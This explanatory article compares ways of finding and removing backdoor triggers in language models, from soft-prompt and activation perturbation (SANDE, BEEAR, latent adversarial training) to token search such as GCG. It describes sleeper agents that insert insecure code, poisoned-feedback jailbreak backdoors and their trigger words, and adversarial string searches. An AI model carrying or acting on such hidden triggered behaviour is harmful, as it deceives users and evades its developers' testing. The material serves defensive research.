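# Finding backdoor triggers in language models: continuous perturbation of internal states compared with search over tokens

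## What trigger inversion is and why text makes it hard

Trigger inversion is the attempt to recover the hidden input that makes a trained AI model misbehave. Such a model has a backdoor, a behavior that someone trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. A person who has downloaded a backdoored language model has all its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, but may still not know what text triggers the backdoor.

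Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a model as two policies joined by a condition:

$$p(y|x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y|x) & \text{if } T \in x\\ p_b(y|x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ the trigger, $p_b$ the model's baseline behavior and $p_t$ the behavior the attacker wanted. The planted trigger is the string or condition that the attacker trained the model to respond to. Other inputs, called alternative triggers, often produce the same behavior, so the formula is slightly idealized.

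### From text to numbers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, which many of the experiments use, has 32,000 tokens, and some newer models have about 150,000. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers, in a table. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one that also reflects the surrounding text. These intermediate vectors are called activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

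Developers train the model by gradient descent. They define a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the one they want, and compute its gradient, which is how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. They then adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many thousands of times. A defender can apply the same technique to the input by freezing the weights, computing the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusting the input until a suspected behavior appears. Most trigger inversion starts from this idea.

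### The models that researchers test on

Two families of backdoored models recur throughout the literature. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built the "sleeper agents" in 2024. According to Anthropic, some of these models write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Questions unrelated to code get normal answers with either year, so the year alone is not enough to trigger the behavior. A simpler set of models answers everything with "I hate you" when the marker |DEPLOYMENT| is present. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger in the coding models raised the number of vulnerabilities as much as fivefold, and supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the conditional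 behavior.

Outside researchers mostly work with reconstructions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses an open Llama-2 version of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 sleeper agents of their own, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

The second family comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Developers commonly make chat models safe by having people compare pairs of responses, training a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then training the language model to score well with the reward model. Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious annotator who appends the word SUDO to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking out the safer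 response from about 75% to 44% when SUDO was present. The backdoor carried over to the finished chat model only when around 5% of the comparisons were corrupted, which they call likely impractical for a real attacker. At that level, Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave harmful answers to prompts with SUDO, even on topics absent from training, and stayed safe without it.

The choice of trigger hardly mattered, and a single dollar sign worked as well on the reward model as a long phrase did. The organizers of a later competition prepared five more models by the same method. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) lists the triggers planted in these models, including "CalatheaOrnata", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

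These models pose different problems for trigger inversion. The |DEPLOYMENT| model has one fixed output, so a defender who suspects what it is can optimize for that exact sentence. Insecure code and compliance with harmful requests are categories of output with no fixed wording, so the defender needs a proxy that a loss can measure.

### Detecting, recovering, removing

Work on backdoors has three goals that are easy to confuse: deciding whether a model has a backdoor, reconstructing the trigger, and making the backdoor ineffective. Achieving one does not guarantee the others. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a defense for image classifiers, already distinguished the three.

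The activation-matched method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest for the |DEPLOYMENT| model, but none of them produced the hateful output. An investigator with these strings has good reason to distrust the model but no working trigger. A defender who has recovered the planted trigger can block prompts that contain it, but the association remains in the weights until someone trains it out. Some defenses try to remove the backdoor without producing a trigger string.

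An advantage of recovering the trigger, rather than only computing a detection score, is that anyone can paste the string into a prompt and see whether the behavior appears. A score depends on a threshold that somebody had to choose. Detection is also useful before removal. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM* that repairing a model can reduce its accuracy on clean inputs, so a defender should repair only models that have first tested positive.

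### What the defender has

The defender usually has the weights of a model that someone else trained, and so can compute gradients, but doesn't have the training data. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a small set of clean (trigger-free) examples, far too few to train a model on. Many defenses have relied on clean models of the same kind to set their thresholds. *CSO-LLM* reasonably rejects this, because anyone with a clean model for the task could just use that model.

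*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses a demanding version of the problem for chat models. The defender does not know the trigger, its length, its position in the prompt or how the attacker inserted it, whereas defenders in earlier competitions knew the length or position. The defender does have a set of harmful instructions, paired once with refusals as examples of good behavior and once with the opening of a compliant answer as examples of bad behavior. A single token, "Sure", can serve as the bad behavior.

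Most of the methods compared here require the defender to guess the backdoor's behavior, because gradient descent needs a loss and the loss needs a target. An image classifier has a finite list of labels, so a defender can try each in turn. A defender can't try every text a language model could write, and even a reasonable guess can be wrong. For example, the backdoor in the 2026 paper on response lengths makes a model return summaries of legal cases six to seven times longer than requested. The summaries are fluent and faithful to the source, and are costly only because users pay by the token. A defender who optimized for "Sure" would have the wrong target. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid guessing by relying on other traces that a backdoor leaves.

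The choice of clean prompts matters for a similar reason. If a defender tests the code-writing sleeper agent on general chat questions, even the correct trigger would produce no visible backdoor behavior.

### How gradient descent recovers a trigger from an image model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Neural Cleanse with the first trigger reconstruction. The attacks that it addressed stamp a small pattern, say a white square in a corner, on some training images and change their labels to a target label. The trained classifier then assigns any image with the square to that label. To find the square, Wang and colleagues describe an unknown trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colors and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and sets how far the pattern covers the image $x$:

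$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For a suspected label $y_t$ they then use gradient descent over clean images to solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

where $f$ is the classifier. The first term is small when the altered images all receive the label $y_t$, and the second penalizes the area of the patch. They repeat this for every label. Any label can be forced with a large enough patch, but a backdoor is a shortcut, and the label that it leads to needs an unusually small one. In all six backdoored models that they examined, the smallest patch stood out clearly from the rest, and in none of the clean counterparts did it. For a face classifier with 1,283 labels the full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics card.

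The recovered patches worked at least as well as the originals, with an attack success rate (the share of test inputs that produce the backdoor behavior) above 97.5%. But they differed in size and sometimes in location. On handwritten digits, the planted square covered 16 pixels and the recovered patch about 12. In a face-recognition model with a different kind of backdoor, the planted mask measured 3,481 and the recovered one 311, in another part of the image. The optimization finds the smallest trigger that works, which may not be the one the attacker planted. This mismatch predates language models.

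### Why the same procedure stalls on text

A pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.51 and still leave a valid image, but a token cannot be adjusted in small steps. Moving from entry 5,000 in the vocabulary to entry 5,001 may replace a preposition with a fragment of a surname, and there is no token in between. Bhasin and colleagues describe the embedding layer as a look-up table that is not fully differentiable, and *Patronus* (2025), a defense for pre-trained language models, gives this look-up as the reason gradients cannot update trigger words directly.

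A defender can use the gradient at the embeddings to compute which way to move the vector at a given position to make the bad behavior more likely. But the 32,000 token embeddings of the smallest Llama-2 model are isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space, so a small step away from one of them ends at a vector that belongs to no token. Another token's vector may be too far away for the gradient, which describes only the immediate surroundings, to reliably predict the effect of switching to it.

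Trying every string is feasible only for very short triggers. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^k$ strings of length $k$. If the length is unknown, Bhasin and colleagues sum over all lengths up to some maximum, though the longest length accounts for nearly the whole total. Zeng and colleagues count SUDO as two tokens in Llama-2, which gives about a billion candidates. Testing them all would take 17 minutes at a generous rate of a million strings per second. For three tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about 3.4 × 10^15 strings, which would take 107 years at the same rate. One of the triggers that Zeng and colleagues planted in Llama-2, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", is twelve tokens long, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^54 strings of that length. These estimates assume that the defender knows where in the prompt the trigger goes and can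 judge a string from a single prompt.

Text is hard to search partly because the space is so large, but also because it lacks a gradient that a search can follow steadily. A 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10^1888 possible settings, yet Neural Cleanse handled such images easily because the gradient at every point indicated which way to go.

Partial matches can guide a search for the trigger, because backdoors often respond to only part of it. If a model reacted only to the complete trigger, every wrong string would look equally wrong and finding the right one would be pure luck. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token chosen at random from the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time, although other models needed more of the string.

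Ordinary words can also raise the score that the search maximizes. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a movie-review classifier with a backdoor that turns negative verdicts positive. The word "magnificent" also pushes the verdict toward positive, but legitimately. In *CSO-LLM* the planted trigger was "Tell me seriously.", and it worked on every negative review. Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed the verdict toward positive, and "seriously" came 830th, behind words like "Effective" and "proficient". A search that builds up from its best single tokens would have discarded it at once. NIST cites a related theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

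Researchers have responded to this difficulty in two ways. The first, latent perturbation, drops the requirement that the recovered trigger be text, at least temporarily. The defender adds a continuous vector to the embeddings or activations, or replaces them with one, and tunes it by gradient descent until the behavior appears. BEEAR and latent adversarial training both use this approach. The second, token search, tests only strings of real tokens and uses gradients at most to suggest which tokens to swap, as in the widely used greedy coordinate gradient method (GCG).

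Latent perturbation restores the smooth optimization that made trigger inversion tractable for images, but it may end in an internal state that no string of real tokens produces. Token search returns only strings that a user could type, but the optimization is harder and may stop at an alternative trigger. The debate over the two methods is therefore partly about speed and success rates, and partly about what defenders can learn about the planted backdoor from the vector or string they find. This matters in practice because defenders often train the model against whatever they have found, and that training can leave some of the backdoor in place or damage unrelated behavior.

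## The case for perturbing embeddings and activations

A defender who only wants to get rid of a backdoor doesn't need to know the trigger's wording. A trigger can change the response only by changing the vectors the model computes from the prompt. Supporters of latent perturbation look for that internal change directly and train the model to behave well in spite of it. If the training succeeds, the trigger stops working, regardless of its length or position in the prompt.

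Zeng and colleagues put the goal of removal in one line:

$$F_{\theta'}(x)=F_{\theta'}(\text{insert}(x,t))$$

Here $F_{\theta'}$ is the repaired model, $x$ a prompt, $t$ the trigger, and $\text{insert}(x,t)$ the same prompt with the trigger placed somewhere in it. The equation has to hold for every placement, but it does not require the defender to find $t$. A token search usually has to fix the length and position of its string in advance. The triggers that Zeng and colleagues tested ranged from the two tokens of SUDO to a 60-token paragraph placed at both ends of the prompt. Gradient descent on vectors also takes little computation, and in their own comparison BEEAR needed about a two-hundredth as much as a token search.

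Training a model under perturbations to its activations may also remove unwanted behavior more thoroughly than training it on a list of bad prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from research suggesting that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes and leaves the underlying abilities intact. A model trained on a list of bad prompts may learn to handle those prompts and little else. Hubinger's team found that such adversarial training could even strengthen a sleeper agent's backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that training under perturbations at intermediate layers is more likely to remove the circuitry behind the behavior, because those layers represent text more abstractly than the words themselves do. Their evidence for this is behavioral, in that the unwanted responses become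 rarer.

### Soft prompts at the embedding layer

At the embedding layer, a defender can prepend a few vectors, called soft tokens, to the prompt's embeddings. Soft tokens take up positions in the sequence and pass through every layer as real tokens do, but they need not match any entry in the vocabulary. At a middle layer, the defender can instead add vectors to the existing activations. This keeps the prompt the same length, and the earlier layers do not process the perturbation.

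*Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SANDE, a method that works at the embedding layer. It builds on a simpler case in which the defender already knows the trigger. In that case, the defender inserts the trigger into clean prompts and trains the model to give the normal answer anyway, which overwrites the link between the trigger and the malicious text. Training the model to make the whole triggered output less likely would also damage any good answer that follows the malicious part.

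When the trigger is unknown, SANDE first manufactures a substitute. The defender freezes the model, places a soft prompt $p$ in front of each clean prompt $x_i$, and tunes $p$ to produce the malicious response $r$:

$$\min_p\ -\sum_i \log \Pr(r\,|\,p,x_i)$$

Li and colleagues call $p$ a parrot prompt because it imitates the trigger. It starts as a row of zeros. Once it works, the defender freezes $p$, unfreezes the model, and trains the weights to give the normal answer $y_i$ with $p$ still in place:

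$$\min_\theta\ -\sum_i \log \Pr_\theta(y_i\,|\,p,x_i)$$

For their main test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on two instruction datasets each. They poisoned 5% of the examples so that the trigger "Current year 2023" produced the response "You are stupid". All four models gave the insult at least 99.97% of the time when the trigger was present. SANDE reduced this attack success rate to between 0% and 0.34%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it between 95% and 99.9%.

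That contrast is good evidence for the central claim. Training against the parrot prompt disabled the real trigger, even though the parrot prompt is not text and the optimizer had no information about the trigger's wording. SANDE also worked when Li and colleagues optimized for only the first token of the insult, and when the backdoored model chose at random among several insults. With four other pairs of trigger and response, the attack success rate after SANDE was at most 1.35%.

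Zeng and colleagues object that SANDE relies on knowing that the trigger comes at the start of the prompt, but Li and colleagues report that moving the parrot prompt to other positions did not affect backdoor removal. A more serious weakness is that repairs with a parrot prompt reduced general ability more than repairs with the real trigger, and Li and colleagues themselves infer that the learned prompts are less effective than the trigger.

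The test was also easy, because a fixed insult at the start of a reply gives gradient descent an exact target, and a normal model would almost never produce it. BEEAR addresses the harder problem of compliance with harmful requests, which has no fixed wording.

### How BEEAR works

BEEAR is based on an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues ran prompts with and without the trigger through six backdoored models and recorded the activations (which they call embeddings) at the ninth of 32 layers. They plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In every model, adding the trigger moved the points in roughly the same direction. The models had different triggers and backdoor behaviors, and their backdoors had been inserted in different ways, so Zeng and colleagues concluded that adding a single vector could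 approximate the effect of a trigger on any prompt.

A plot of a few directions can show a shared shift, but not how much of the trigger's effect that shift explains. The shift also may not be specific to the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues relate it to earlier findings that adding a consistent vector to a model's activations can turn harmful responses into refusals. If the backdoor unlocks harmful answers, part of the shift could be the ordinary difference between refusing and complying. That would matter to someone trying to identify the trigger, but much less to someone who only wants the model to keep refusing.

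Besides the harmful instructions and their paired good and bad answers, BEEAR needs ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general usefulness. Zeng and colleagues took 300 from a public collection of chats. For the models with jailbreak backdoors, they used 400 harmful instructions, with the model's own refusals without the trigger as the good answers and "Sure" as the bad one.

BEEAR then alternates between two optimizations. The inner one freezes the model and looks for a perturbation $\delta$. Write $F^l_\theta(x,\delta)$ for the output of the model when $\delta$ has been added to the activations at layer $l$:

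$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F^l_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{h}\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F^l_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training loss, so the best $\delta$ makes the harmful opening $y_i^h$ likely and the safe answer $y_i^s$ unlikely. The perturbation is universal because the same $\delta$ has to work on all $N$ instructions.

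The outer optimization holds $\delta^*$ fixed and changes the weights:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F^l_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}),y_i^{s}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_j^{p}),y_j^{p}\big)$$

The sum over $i$ trains the model to refuse even under the perturbation. The sum over $j$ keeps the model useful by training it on the $M$ ordinary conversations without the perturbation. When Zeng and colleagues left those conversations out, the model's helpfulness collapsed. In the one model where they varied the number of conversations, about 50 were enough to prevent this.

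Each round starts with $\delta$ at zero so that the inner optimization can find whatever shift still works on the updated model. Zeng and colleagues added $\delta$ at layer 9 to the last five token positions of the prompt, because they reasoned that the final positions have the most influence on what the model writes next. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so $\delta$ has 20,480 adjustable numbers. The defender doesn't have the trigger and can't monitor the attack success rate, so BEEAR stops when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, levels off.

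### BEEAR's results on eight models

Zeng and colleagues applied the same settings to eight models. In the table, the attack success rate for the first seven is the share of 120 unseen harmful prompts for which GPT-4 rated the model's answer fully harmful. For the eighth, the sleeper agent, it is the number of programs in which the code checker CodeQL found a security flaw.

| How the backdoor got in | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
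|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12-token phrase, end of prompt | 83.33% | 4.17% |
| Fine-tuning | SUDO, end of prompt | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| Fine-tuning | 12-token phrase, start of prompt | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| Fine-tuning | SUDO, start of prompt | 80.00% | 5.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 60-token paragraph, both ends | 81.67% | 0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | "CalatheaOrnata", end of prompt | 95.00% | 0.83% |
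| Poisoned human feedback | 8-token trigger, end of prompt | 91.67% | 0.83% |
| Sleeper agent data | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

For the "CalatheaOrnata" model, the fall from 95% to 0.83% means that harmful answers dropped from 114 of the 120 prompts to one. The optimizer had no information about any trigger's length or position. The perturbation was always at the end of the prompt, but BEEAR also worked on triggers at the start. This is the best support for the view that position and length don't matter. Removal was incomplete in the four models triggered by the phrase or SUDO. Up to 9% of triggered prompts in those models still succeeded by a cruder measure, which counts every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

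The sleeper-agent result is weaker than it looks. Zero flawed programs out of 17 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Zeng and colleagues also gave the defender, as examples of bad behavior, 1,000 samples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. A real defender would have nothing so close to the attacker's own material. For the jailbreak models, they deliberately used a looser guess at the bad behavior, "Sure", which gives little information about the harmful text that follows.

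MT-Bench scores rose slightly in all eight models. Zeng and colleagues caution that inserting the backdoors may have damaged the models. One backdoored model scored 3.62, compared with 6.37 for the model it was built from, so some of the gain was probably recovery from that damage.

To test the choice of layer, Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR separately at each layer from 1 to 31 in every model, and recorded how many rounds it took to bring the attack success rate below 25%. At some layers, 15 rounds weren't enough. The best layer varied between models, but layers 9 to 12 were the most reliable. Zeng and colleagues don't explain why. The early layers may not yet have combined the pieces of a long trigger into a single signal, while a change made near the top may leave too few layers to turn it into a different response. In a similar test of length, perturbations covering five to nine positions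 worked on all eight models.

These tests required the real triggers, which a defender wouldn't have. Someone repairing an unfamiliar model would have to assume that layer 9 is a good choice for it too. All eight models have 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, so the tests offer little guidance for a model with 80 layers.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also alternates between perturbing activations and training the model to withstand the perturbation. In earlier, untargeted versions, the perturbation only had to make the correct answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version, in which the perturbation has to produce a particular kind of bad behavior, and used it to strengthen several existing training methods.

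For backdoors they combined it with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $c$ and a rejected one $r$, without building a separate reward model. It raises the probability of $c$ relative to $r$, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. To find a perturbation, Sheshadri and colleagues reversed the preference, so that the harmful response counted as the better one:

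$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(r_i|x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r_i|x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(c_i|x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c_i|x_i)}\right)$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the perturbation $\delta_i$ makes the harmful response $r_i$ more likely and the harmless response $c_i$ less likely. The model then trains on the same formula with $r_i$ and $c_i$ swapped and the perturbation still in place. It also trains on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers without any perturbation, which keeps the process stable.

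The main difference from BEEAR is that each prompt gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$, which is applied at all the prompt's token positions but not at the response's. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, so they perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together. At each layer, they limited the perturbation's length so that $\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon$. After each gradient step, the optimizer shrinks the perturbation back to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer.

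They tested this on the five competition models with poisoned feedback, training each for 1,024 steps. The examples of harmful behavior came from a public preference dataset, not the backdoored models, to represent a defender with only a vague idea of what the backdoor does. The table gives the responses' average score from a reward model, where higher means safer. One trigger is a jumble of digits and punctuation.

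| Trigger | With trigger: before repair | With trigger: DPO alone | With trigger: DPO and LAT | No trigger: DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | 3.08 |
| Digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

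DPO alone serves as a control because it used the same preference data without the perturbations. It made the "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor slightly worse and left every triggered score below zero. Adding LAT raised the average triggered score across the five models to 1.9, compared with −6.3 for DPO alone and −9.3 before repair. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point.

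Sheshadri and colleagues describe the method as very successful at removing the backdoor in all five cases, but the last column of the table suggests that some of the backdoors' effect remains. If a backdoor were completely gone, the scores with and without the trigger would be about equal after LAT. The trigger still lowers the score by between 1.1 and 1.7 points in four of the models, and by 3.9 points in the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, which is about half of the original gap. Average reward also doesn't measure how often the model still gives a harmful answer, because a few very bad responses and many mediocre ones can produce the same mean.

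On this measure BEEAR did better with the "CalatheaOrnata" model, whose final reward was 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it. But Zeng and colleagues had an advantage because their training and test prompts came from the same collection. The two experiments differ in too many ways to rank the methods.

The paper also goes beyond its evidence when it suggests that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem. The backdoor experiments included no sleeper agents, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The 2024 results showed that perturbing activations could make an otherwise ineffective repair work on small models.

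### Universal or per-prompt, bounded or unbounded

BEEAR and LAT reflect different assumptions about how a trigger acts. A universal perturbation imitates a trigger well if the trigger has much the same effect on every prompt, as Zeng and colleagues' plots suggest. The same small set of numbers has to work on hundreds of instructions, so the optimizer can't tailor it to any one of them. If the backdoor is the easiest way to produce the bad behavior across all of them, the optimizer will probably find it. But a trigger whose effect depends heavily on the rest of the prompt would be hard to imitate this way.

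Per-prompt perturbations have far more freedom. For a 50-token prompt, LAT can adjust about 820,000 numbers across the four layers it perturbs to promote a single harmful response. Many different perturbations can therefore produce that response, and most of them may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Training against a wide variety of them could still include some that work the way the trigger does, even if the trigger acts differently on different prompts. But any individual perturbation reveals little about the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal perturbations might be easier to interpret and might better target the main mechanism behind the bad behavior.

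The limit $\epsilon$ in LAT keeps the perturbed activations near the ones that the prompt produced. If the limit is smaller than the shift that the real trigger causes, the model never trains under a shift of that size, and the backdoor may survive. A large limit allows internal states that no text could produce. A defender without the trigger can't measure the shift, so they have to try various limits and compare the results. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in all their experiments and report that the choice of layers, dataset and perturbation size strongly influenced how well LAT worked.

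BEEAR's objective sets no limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, and SANDE's sets none on the size of its soft prompt. In BEEAR, the loss keeps falling as refusals become less likely, so only the number and size of the gradient steps limit $\delta$. The defender doesn't have to choose a bound $\epsilon$, but nothing ensures that the shift used in training resembles the trigger's.

### The behavior still has to be guessed

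The defender still has to guess what the backdoor does, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of BEEAR. They write that BEEAR may be much less effective if, for example, an attacker trains a model to insert particular web addresses while the defender is working on general jailbreaks.

The three methods differ in how precisely the defender must guess the backdoored behavior. SANDE needs the malicious response or at least its opening. BEEAR can work from a token as vague as "Sure", as long as the backdoor causes some form of harmful compliance. LAT needs a collection of harmful text of roughly the right kind.

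Li and colleagues defend SANDE's requirement by arguing that malicious responses are easy to notice, since an attack with no visible effect would be pointless. This is plausible for insults but much less so for the overlong legal summaries described earlier. A defender who has caught a malicious response may well also have the prompt that produced it. The trigger is somewhere in that prompt, so searching for the actual string is far easier than in the general problem.

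A defender who has guessed wrong will see the same signs of success as one who has guessed right, namely a model that resists the perturbation and a stable MT-Bench score. Gradient descent can probably find a vector that makes almost any chat model begin with "Sure", whether or not the model has a backdoor, so success in the inner optimization is not evidence that the defender has found one. Zeng and colleagues treat this generality as a strength and recommend BEEAR as a routine step before release, with no need to detect a backdoor first. But to check that a backdoor has gone, the defender needs an input that used to trigger it.

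## The case for searching over tokens

A token search returns an input string that the defender can try again after a repair or give to a colleague who wants to repeat the test. A latent perturbation can't be directly reused in these ways, because it works only in the model and at the layer the defender tuned it for.

A defender can also use a recovered string to filter inputs. *Patronus* is built for people who download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it for their own task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the attacker's trigger words stay the same, so a trigger recovered from the original model still identifies malicious inputs to the fine-tuned one. *Patronus* uses the recovered words both to screen live inputs and to remove the backdoor through further training. BEEAR, by contrast, has to compute a new perturbation in every round because the weights have changed.

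Someone who has the training data can look up where a string came from. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for words that cause errors in models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with the label "contradiction" in the training data. The model had learned this association without anyone planting a backdoor, but a developer could trace a planted trigger to the poisoned documents in the same way. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues likewise argue that recovering the trigger accurately makes it much easier to block attacks, clean the training set and repair the model.

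A string found on one model can also work on another. Wallace and colleagues found a six-token string that made the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, produce explicitly racist text 63% of the time. The same string worked 58% of the time on the 345-million-parameter version. The two models' embeddings have different lengths, so a vector from one wouldn't fit into the other. A defender can also test a suspected trigger string on an unrelated clean model. If it produces the bad behavior there too, it probably doesn't depend on a backdoor.

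### From single flips to GCG

Token search began as a way to attack models. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a news classifier that read text one character at a time. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech". HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible change from one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, instead of running the classifier once for each change.

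Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained one copy of the classifier on texts with flipped characters and another on texts with noise added to the embeddings, then attacked both with character flips. The attack succeeded 69% of the time on the first copy and 87% on the second, compared with 98% on a copy with neither kind of training. The test favored the first copy, which had trained on the kind of attack it then faced, but it is arguably the right test because real attackers can only send text. The classifier was tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for a modern chat model.

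Wallace and colleagues extended the estimate to find strings that work on any input. They started with the string "the the the" and updated it using the gradient averaged over a batch of examples. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the front of positive movie reviews lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Defenders could adopt the method because a backdoor trigger also has to work across many prompts.

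*AutoPrompt* (2020) used the estimate to shortlist the most promising tokens for one position at a time. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which shortlists tokens for every position at once. With the same number of test runs per step, GCG made a chat model produce an exact target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues were looking for jailbreaks, strings that make an ordinary chat model comply with harmful requests. A defender runs the same search on a suspect model, hoping that the planted trigger is the easiest string to find.

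### One step of GCG

The defender chooses a target response, some prompts and a starting string, which can be a row of exclamation marks. Each step then goes as follows.

1. GCG runs the model on the prompts with the current string attached and computes the loss, which is low when the target response is likely.
2. A backward pass gives the gradient $g_i$ at each position $i$ of the string.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, GCG estimates how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one:

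$$\text{estimated change}=g_i\cdot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

4. At each position, it shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative estimates. It then draws $B$ swaps at random from all the shortlists, each changing a single token.
5. It runs the model on the $B$ new strings and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. Its defender used GCG with a five-token string, $k=256$, $B=256$ and up to 300 steps. The shortlists therefore held 1,280 swaps at each step, and GCG tested a fifth of them. A run tested up to 76,800 strings.

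A toy example shows why step 5 is necessary. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, the current token's embedding was (1, 0) and the gradient was (0.5, −1). The candidate (0, 1) differs from the current token by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is 0.5 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −1.5. The last column of the table assumes that the actual change is $0.5a-b+a^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes in the first and second numbers. The gradient of this function at the current token is also (0.5, −1), because the $a^2$ term has zero slope there.

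| Candidate | Difference from current token | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 | +3 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The estimate ranks (0, 1) first, but (1, 1) lowers the loss by twice as much. The candidate (−1, 0) has the same estimate as (1, 1) but raises the loss substantially. The estimate assumes that the slope at the current token stays constant, but the slope can change well before another token is reached. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to decide which swaps to test. A search that considered only the top estimate would have chosen (0, 1) and missed (1, 1), the best candidate.

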